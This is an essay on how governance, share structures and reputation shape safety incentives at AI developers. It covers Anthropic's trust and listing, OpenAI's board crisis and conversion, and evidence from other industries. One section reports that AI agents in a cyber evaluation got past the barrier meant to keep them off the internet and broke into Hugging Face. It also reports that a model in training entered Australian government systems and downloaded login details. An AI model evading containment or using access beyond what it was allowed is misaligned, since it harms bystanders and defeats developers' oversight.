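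*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's board in early October, before the company listed its shares. The trust had the right to appoint a majority, four of the seven directors, but it did not have a majority because one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

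It is also unclear who would discipline the trustees. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company and some large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue trustees for costing them money, but probably not for allowing something dangerous and profitable. It also cites research finding that companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, do well when the foundation's directors see themselves as owners. The trustees' one-year terms make that attitude less likely.

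Founders control Google and Meta through shares with extra votes. Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller part of the shares, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Other shareholders can't vote them out, whether they give outside harm a high weight or ignore it. At Meta, shareholder activists raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, and founder control let the company resist these calls for more caution. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. DeepMind, as part of Google, has no protected board of its own, and it negotiated for years for more legal independence until Google ended the talks in 2021.

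| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can remove those people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI before October 2025 | The nonprofit's existing directors | Only the directors themselves |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The nonprofit foundation | Only the foundation's own directors |
| Anthropic | The trust for a majority, mainly the founders for the rest | Trustees elect one another, but others can override the trust |
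| Alphabet and Meta | The founders, through extra votes | Nobody, while they keep their shares |

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. They argue that shareholders may care about others, but only to the extent that they feel responsible for what happens.

Suppose a company that avoids polluting is worth $100 a share. A bidder who would let it pollute offers $110, and anyone who refuses will be left with shares worth $100. One shareholder would give up $25 to prevent the pollution, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But if her share has only a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth 2.5 cents to her and will probably cost her $10. She sells, and so do thousands of others who would have preferred a clean company.

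Directors who want to stay in control anticipate a takeover bid and pollute first, so that no bidder can offer shareholders more. Hart and Zingales expect companies to drift toward profit even without a bidder, because directors believe they have a duty to maximize shareholder value. A founder can resist this drift by writing social aims into the charter, issuing shares with unequal votes or setting up a board like a charitable foundation's, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders.

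*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic used such defences against the wrong people. A young company cannot pay its best researchers or its computing supplier entirely in cash, so it pays them partly in equity. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, then want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or their servers. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its access to servers.

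Equity also changes how employees feel about risk. Someone paid only a salary gains little if a gamble succeeds and may lose their job if it fails, while someone with shares can become rich if it succeeds. Staff with shares may therefore push the whole company towards profit, which is a separate problem from unsold shares discouraging an individual from leaving.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

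On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six board members (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Greg Brockman as chair. They gave little public explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need anyone else's approval. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and no vote.

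Brockman resigned the same day. Investors pressed for Altman's return, but talks over the weekend failed. The board then appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and it assured OpenAI's other employees of jobs too. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

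Many of the signatories had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and staff had rarely been able to sell before. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero.

Altman returned four days after the board dismissed him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. The share sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

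*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. OpenAI's summary of that review added that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety. So the staff were not voting for profit over safety. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, out of anger at a board that would not explain itself, or because everyone around them was signing. The Harvard chapter describes its own account, in which equity drove the revolt, as speculation.

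The limits of the OpenAI board's power are clearer than the motives. Toner reportedly told the company's executives that letting it collapse could be consistent with its mission. In principle she was right, since a nonprofit board may prefer no company to a dangerous one. But closing a company doesn't stop its research if the researchers have jobs waiting elsewhere, and OpenAI's would have carried on at Microsoft, under a board elected by ordinary shareholders.

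Staff pressure can therefore lower θ, the weight on outside harm, as well as raise it. The threat to leave is equally powerful whether researchers want more testing or a higher share price. Guardians who want to restrain a company against the wishes of its staff need some of the staff on their side beforehand, and OpenAI's board had prepared almost nobody.

One proposed remedy is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted from the company's mission may choose easy targets. Such awards also usually run for three years, while some harms would appear much later. A company could also borrow from investors who accept low returns in exchange for a commitment to its mission, and pay staff in cash. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* doubts that enough such investors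 exist.

### OpenAI's conversion

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own a large stake but lose control. It argued that it could not raise enough money to build AGI from donations and investments with capped returns. Investors were also pushing for a restructuring. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, led a $40 billion funding round in 2025 that could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

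The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the plan in court. In May 2025, after talks with both, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion that October, removing the old caps on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over fifteen years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

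The foundation kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. Its safety and security committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. The attorneys general also obtained advance notice of significant governance changes and a commitment that, on safety and security questions, the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

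On paper, that commitment sets θ to 1 for one class of decisions. The commitment is stronger than the general duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors may trade safety against returns. But the directors still have to recognize that a decision involves safety, and releasing a model early or cutting a research budget can look like ordinary business.

The foundation is less independent of the company than its powers suggest. At first the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the foundation's board. OpenAI promised to have at least two directors in that position within a year, but most of the people who would have to overrule the company would still sit on the company's board.

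Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, alleging that they "stole a charity". He wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, both men removed and the restructuring reversed, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the case.

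The jury never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission (Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). California law gave Musk three years to bring a claim over the charity. He said he concluded that the charity was gone only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, but the jury found that he knew of the relevant conduct by 2021. Musk planned to appeal (CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). A rule like this makes gradual drift from a mission hard to challenge, because a donor may have little harm to show at the first step and may run out of time while waiting for clearer evidence.

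Enforcement therefore rests mostly with the two attorneys general. One critic of the structure told Fortune (2026) that if the October 2025 agreement made a stock-market listing difficult, OpenAI might ask them to modify it.

### Anthropic sells shares to the public

Anthropic's first large funding round raised $124 million, and the company soon needed far more money than investors who shared its worries could supply. Private investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Anthropic published its prospectus in October and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November.

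The prospectus set out five classes of share. The trust keeps its Class T share and its power over a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can decide. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Large partners such as Google and Amazon get shares without general voting rights.

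Financial ownership is distributed differently from voting power. The founders' holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 9% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and a price of about $83 a share. The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote even if Anthropic issues more stock, so the founders could raise money for years without being outvoted.

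The founders' voting majority blocks most of the mechanism that Hart and Zingales described, because a hostile bidder cannot win by buying shares from the public. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported that Anthropic told investors the structure could make unwanted takeovers harder. The structure also makes the founders' motives matter more, because if those motives change, the other shareholders cannot outvote them and the trust is the only formal check.

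However, others can override the trust. In June, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. Under the new structure, the founders and employees can together overrule it, the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees vote on these special matters through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. In early October, loops found no override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

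The case for an override is that a few trustees who serve short terms and answer to nobody could make a terrible decision. OpenAI showed how badly things can go when staff and the board disagree. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that "stability is a key" and that the company did not want to fall apart. But with an override, the trust cannot stop the founders and staff when they agree on something dangerous, so it protects the mission against outside investors much better than against Anthropic itself. In February 2026, when the trust already existed, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development.

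Anthropic warned investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" and lower the value of the shares. It also warned that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. It acknowledged that advanced AI could pose existential risks and that the company could not promise to achieve its purpose. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in 318 pages.

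These passages are weak evidence of what Anthropic will do. Companies list every plausible danger in a prospectus because investors can sue over any they leave out, so a purely commercial AI company with good lawyers might have written much the same. thezvi thought the document downplayed both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The document also made clear that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that its plans depended on using AI to improve AI.

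The warnings do not seem to have deterred investors. Demand for the shares exceeded $500 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. The offering raised a record $93.5 billion. Buyers either thought the growth was worth the risk that the company would sacrifice profit for its principles, or did not expect it to do so.

Anthropic's shares soon fell below their $83 offer price. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, but on 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91, according to Faridi (2026) in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. The fall is weak evidence of how investors regard the mission, because technology shares had fallen widely the week before. Facebook also dropped below its offer price on its second trading day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below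 US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

OpenAI has relied on private money for longer. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. If that valuation included the new money, the round alone would have diluted the foundation's 26% stake to about 22%, though the foundation's right to appoint the board does not depend on the stake's size. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but does not plan one before 2027, and it still has to satisfy investors in the meantime. Amazon and Nvidia are superstakeholders in the Harvard chapter's sense because they also sell computing power or chips.

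### What a listing changes

A listed company must publish audited accounts every year and results every quarter, and it must promptly disclose certain important events. Investors can sue if it misleads them about something that matters to the share price. Listing therefore makes a false claim about safeguards riskier for Anthropic, since far more people can buy its shares and lose money on them. But the compensation goes to shareholders, not to the people a model harmed. A company can also lower its risk of being sued by promising less, so the law may discourage specific safety claims as well as false ones.

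Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue over how directors balance profit and mission. In Delaware, shareholders of a public benefit corporation normally need 2% of the shares to bring such a suit, but in a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would cost $30 billion, while $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A charity worried about AI could afford the $2 million stake, and so could a hedge fund that thought the company was spending too much on safety. Courts defer to directors, so the main effect of either suit may be publicity.

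Some new shareholders may want more caution than the old ones did. An index fund that owns shares in Anthropic also owns shares in the banks, insurers and hospitals that a $5 trillion cyberattack would damage. This gives it a financial reason to consider more of the harm than a venture capitalist who invests mostly in AI companies would. Under Anthropic's structure, though, such funds can only try to persuade the founders.

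A higher valuation also gives all shareholders more to lose. In the model of safety spending, a company worth $1.5 trillion that cares only about its owners has a θ of 0.30 in Ball's cyberattack example. Its remaining risk is 0.13%, compared with 0.25% for a company worth $800 billion. But c, the full cost of a dollar of caution, may rise too. If c doubled, the remaining risk would be 0.27%, cancelling the benefit of the higher valuation.

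Anthropic's computing contracts could make a long pause in sales of a new model expensive, even if the pause lost the company no staff or market position. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, according to reporting that thezvi quotes, and it cannot cancel most of these deals. The payments come to $45–64 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $16.8 billion, corresponds to about $67 billion a year. Google and Amazon, which are among its investors, would collect about half of the payments.

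However, the company could survive a short pause. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover these contracts for two or three years, ignoring its other costs. Delaying one model would therefore slow growth but not bankrupt the company. Investors may still punish it for the delay, since thezvi described even the third quarter's 45% revenue growth as disappointing by Anthropic's standards.

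Founders and staff now see the cost of such a decision in the share price every day. At $81.91, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each of them $2 billion on paper. The founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, so about $400 million of that would be a personal loss. But a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a higher price. Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth over $280 million to the underwriters a day after trading began, only about 1.4% of each of their holdings.

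Some employees could also sell part of their holdings from the first day and more after earnings announcements. OpenAI's staff had one pending share sale to worry about in 2023, whereas Anthropic's employees can see what caution costs them whenever the market is open. Those with Class E shares can also vote on whether to overrule the trust.

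## Reputation with customers, governments and the public

If customers prefer a developer they trust, a good reputation is worth money to investors too, so caution does not always lower a share price. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that failing to manage the risks of AI could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the risk factors also include Dario Amodei's reputation.

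### What keeps a seller honest

Many promises about quality are hard to enforce in court. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that sellers keep them anyway when they depend on repeat business. Customers who discover that a seller has cheated stop buying from it. The seller therefore keeps its promise as long as the profit on future sales, discounted to today, exceeds the gain from breaking it. This requires a price above cost, because a seller who only breaks even has no future profit to lose.

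In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Carl Shapiro described the extra profit from a good reputation as a return on an investment. A company has to sell good quality at a loss for a while before customers will pay more for it, and the later premium repays that loss.

Suppose a service costs $10 a year per customer to provide carefully and $6 to provide carelessly, and the interest rate is 10%. A company that cheats saves $4 per customer for a year, and then its customers find out and leave. A profit of 40 cents a year forever is worth $4 today, so if careful service earns more than 40 cents a year per customer, the company loses more than it gains by cheating.

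Discovery is usually less certain than that. Let S be what a company saves each year by cutting corners, q the yearly chance that this ruins its name, and V the value of the business it would then lose. Cutting corners pays when

S > q · V

If an AI developer worth $800 billion carelessly creates a 0.2% yearly chance of a disaster that would destroy it, avoiding that chance is worth $1.6 billion a year to the company (0.002 × $800 billion), enough to pay for a lot of testing. But if the disaster did $5 trillion of damage, avoiding it would be worth $10 billion a year to everyone together. The company would turn down a safeguard that cost $5 billion a year, even though the total benefit would be twice its cost. In the example of the $10 service, a 0.2% chance of discovery would raise the margin needed for honesty from 40 cents to $200.

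The argument also assumes that the company expects to do ordinary business for a long time. A developer who thinks one company will soon dominate the industry may care much more about winning. If winning were worth $3 trillion, rushing to raise the chance of winning by one percentage point would be worth $30 billion, as much as avoiding the 0.2% risk for almost nineteen years.

### Disasters that give no warning

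A restaurant that serves bad fish gets complaints within days, but a careless AI developer can go years without a disaster. If a careless developer runs a 0.2% risk of disaster each year, it has a 98% chance of getting through ten years without one, compared with 99.8% for a developer ten times as careful. Someone who initially thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless would, after ten years without a disaster, still put the chance of carelessness at 49.5%. Customers therefore cannot use a clean record to pick out the careful company, and a manager who halves the safety budget will most likely get through the decade with higher profits and no disaster.

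Smaller failures can give a company some of the incentive to be careful. Suppose the same carelessness had a 10% chance each year of causing an embarrassing but survivable accident that cost the company 5% of its value, or $40 billion. The expected loss would be $4 billion a year, two and a half times the expected loss from the disaster. Reputation can therefore discourage catastrophic risks if they have the same causes as frequent, visible accidents and if customers leave after those accidents.

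### Polluters and fraudsters

Studies of other industries suggest that this second condition often fails. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the stock market value American companies lost after breaking environmental rules with what they paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs. Any loss beyond these legal costs would be a loss of reputation, because investors would be expecting customers or suppliers to leave.

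Economists collected 478 environmental violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured how far each company's shares moved, relative to the market, over the two days around the first press report. The average fall was 1.69% for allegations and 1.58% for formal charges, according to *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova. In the 148 cases where the economists could also find the penalties, fines and damages averaged $13.2 million and clean-up or compliance costs averaged $93.6 million, in 2000 dollars.

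These costs were enough to account for the fall in share prices. When cases first reported in the press at settlement were excluded, the costs left about a fifth of the loss for reputation to explain, and that remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Share prices also fell further when the eventual fine was larger, while the kind of harm made no clear difference. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law disciplines polluters and reputation adds little.

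The sample ends before social media and before large investors took much interest in the environment. However, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer data and again found no significant loss of reputation. Share prices fell less than in the earlier study. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the size of the companies, so companies faced weaker discipline overall.

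*Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (Flammer, 2013) reports more encouraging results. It found that share prices of listed American companies from 1980 to 2009 fell on news of environmental harm and rose on news of responsible conduct. Expected fines could explain the falls, but the rises are harder to explain that way. The rises suggest that investors see some commercial value in good behaviour, but not that losing that value would deter a company from a profitable risk.

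When a company is found to have falsified its accounts, lost reputation makes up about two-thirds of the fall in its value, according to *Cost to firms of cooking the books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008). The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty and more than 2.5 times the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the company's value, so the fall in value was much more than a return to the correct price.

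Victims can penalize a company when they do business with it. Deceived investors demand higher returns, and customers and suppliers who no longer trust the company demand better terms. People who live downstream of a polluting chemical plant probably weren't buying its chemicals, so they have no business to withdraw. The plant's customers still get the same product, perhaps at a lower price because the plant spent less on filters.

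Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be third parties rather than the developer's customers. For example, a hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the model's developer. Some customers will care about the harm to the hospital, but others may prefer a developer whose model refuses fewer requests.

### Volkswagen and Boeing

Volkswagen harmed both its customers and bystanders. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two days. The main American settlement, in 2016, was worth up to $14.7 billion, including up to $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate owners and $2.7 billion to reduce pollution. People who had breathed the exhaust got much less attention than car owners. Volkswagen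 still sold more vehicles in 2016 than any other carmaker.

Boeing is a harder test for the idea that customers punish a company that harms them. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Everyone knew Boeing had made the planes, and airlines could not fly them for around twenty months. The crashes and grounding cost Boeing many billions of dollars. But regulators, rather than customers, grounded the planes, and airlines could turn to only one other large manufacturer, which had a long waiting list. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, so the earlier losses had evidently not been enough to make Boeing fix its quality control.

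Frontier AI also has few suppliers. A business that has built its software around one model can switch suppliers more easily than an airline can, but the alternatives may have similar problems.

### When companies share a reputation

The public often cannot tell one company in an industry from another. Economists found that the Volkswagen scandal also reduced American sales of BMW and Mercedes-Benz cars. When that happens, companies share the damage from one another's accidents.

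A shared reputation can both help and harm safety. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* argues that a lawsuit against an industry leader gives its peers a reason to clean up, because their own customers and investors will reassess them. But companies that share a reputation are also tempted to leave prevention to each other. If an accident would cost each of four developers $50 billion, preventing it is worth $200 billion to the group, but the developer who could prevent it counts only its own $50 billion.

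In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The American chemical makers' association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow common codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with local communities. In its early years, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for members who ignored the codes.

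King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They compared toxic releases at members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for size and type of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. Companies with dirtier plants were also more likely to join. They gained the most from the programme's reputation, and because nobody checked, they could benefit from it without changing much.

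The study suggests caution about voluntary promises by AI developers, which often resemble the early version of Responsible Care. A programme with inspections and expulsions might have done better, so the study doesn't show that joint programmes must fail.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reported. The company had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, and had relaxed their safeguards for the test. The agents got around the barrier meant to keep them off the internet and then entered other organizations' systems.

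Up to 700 agents worked together on the attack on Hugging Face, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, which covered a talk by the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf. Wolf said they stole no critical data. The attack was still a clear warning about a developer's control over its models, and it was reported widely enough for OpenAI's customers to read about it.

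Hugging Face, the victim, was forgiving. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). But an executive at Presidio, a large American technology reseller, called the incident "extremely scary". The reseller's reaction matters more commercially because resellers advise the companies that buy AI.

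But there is little sign that buyers left. In late September, Axios (2026) cited unnamed sources for the figure in its headline, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Reports from August had put that revenue above $40 billion. The numbers are uncertain, and OpenAI released a much better model between those reports, which could have hidden some losses. thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when the break-in happened, and blames the quality of Anthropic's models rather than its reputation on safety.

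Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI also had no rival with a clean record to switch to. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face*, written for corporate security chiefs, covered the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents together.

SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that, in response to the attack, Hugging Face now advises businesses to keep a capable model of their own ready. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the safeguards blocked them, because a model could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. They instead ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own computers to go through a record of more than 17,000 events. This advice has little to do with punishing OpenAI, and Hugging Face doesn't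 object to the safeguards, but businesses that follow the advice will depend less on the developers whose models have them.

Governments reacted more strongly than customers. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also had to apologize to Australia on 28 September because its models had entered several government websites without permission during training in June. In the worst case, a model was asked to find how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it couldn't find the figures, it gained access to a non-public part of a Medicare statistics service, ran commands there and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI said the model had not reached patient records.

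OpenAI paused training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools, and it promised Australia a group of independent local experts to recommend better incident reporting by the end of the year. Pressure from officials, fear of further accidents and concern for its reputation could each have led to these steps, and these causes are difficult to separate.

The Australian case shows how much the reputational check depends on somebody reporting incidents. The public did not know about the June intrusions for about three months, so they did not harm OpenAI's reputation during that time. OpenAI admitted that it should have told the authorities sooner. A company that worries about its reputation has a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about any that happen.

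### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms barred the American military from using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked the company to remove these limits, and it refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts, including those of other suppliers.

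Anthropic sued over both declarations. In August a federal judge in California struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had reacted to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not to its public statements about safety (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

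A limit that reassures the public can look like a defect to the customer. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during fighting. The appeal judges did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says they cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection to a possible operation.

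Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then, a contractor that uses Claude in government work risks disruption even though Anthropic won in California, because the government needed to win only once (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

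Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. No court has confirmed the amount, and Anthropic has a reason to estimate high because it is suing. At its third-quarter sales rate of about $67 billion a year, a $3 billion loss would be 4–5% of annual revenue, which would hurt the company but which it could clearly survive.

The dispute may also have made other government actions more damaging. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a warning in the company's prospectus that such measures, whatever their outcome, could cause "significant reputational harm", including among customers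 and employees.

Anthropic also gained some support, but any commercial benefit is harder to identify than its losses in government work. CNBC reported at the end of February that Claude had become the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and staff at rival developers signed a letter supporting limits on military use. Free downloads bring in little money directly, though, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. The company later sold its shares easily, but buyers had its rapid growth to consider as well as its principles.

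Refusing the Pentagon was an expensive way for Anthropic to build a reputation, and in Klein and Leffler's account the expense is part of what makes such a signal believable. Customers can reasonably infer that Anthropic will keep some promises when a powerful buyer wants it to break them. That doesn't show that it would delay a model because of a small chance of catastrophe, since there may be no public dispute over the delay and no one to praise the company for it.

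National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could let the government use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operations. This gives other developers that sell to the military a reason to impose fewer restrictions from the start, and some may have concluded that they should.

Anthropic's record also does not fully match its reputation for restraint. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes a reported connection between its technology and an American strike on a school in Iran that killed about 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that even such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

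### Safety ratings and their readers

Outside ratings could help customers who want to buy from a careful developer but cannot tell which developers are careful. The best known is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on the safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases more dangerous models.

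| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | F |
| DeepSeek | F |
| Mistral | F |

These grades come from Min's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026). No company got an A in any area, and the experts judged all nine to be failing on existential threats, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to stop development if risks became too high. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quotes them accusing the four of "moving the goalposts".

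The grades have limits. The experts worked from public documents and from what the companies told them, so a developer with good paperwork will score better than an equally careful one that publishes little. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's questions, and Mistral said the method did not suit its approach to developing models. The index also came out days before the break-in at Hugging Face, which hardly anyone would have expected from OpenAI's grade of C.

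It is even less clear that buyers use the grades. Anthropic came first but still had trouble competing with OpenAI that quarter. Perhaps buyers saw no important difference between a C+ and a C. An F might matter more, for instance to a bank that has to explain its choice of supplier to a regulator, but there is no good evidence that customers have left xAI or Mistral over theirs. If four leading companies weaken their promises within a short time, customers who object have few alternatives. The institute fears that each company that does so puts pressure on the others to follow.

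### Which conduct reputation can reach

Reputation restrains a company best when outsiders can see what it did, trace it to the company, and take their business elsewhere because its actions harmed them. Much of an AI developer's everyday conduct meets these conditions, but very little of the conduct that could cause a catastrophe does.

| Conduct | Can outsiders see it and trace it? | Who is worse off? | Likely loss of custom |
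|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking a customer's data | Usually, before long | The customer | Large |
| Releasing an unreliable model | Yes, within days | The customer | Large |
| Letting test agents break into other systems | Only if someone reports it | A bystander | Small so far |
| Weakening a published safety promise | Yes | Nobody immediately | Small |
| Skipping a test for a rare but terrible danger | Hardly ever | Possibly everyone | None until a disaster |

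The judgements in the last column are rough, but the pattern fits both the older studies and the events of 2026. It also implies that a developer may spend heavily on safety that customers notice, such as preventing embarrassing answers, while neglecting to protect its models from theft. An outsider could easily mistake the visible safety work for evidence that the models are secure.

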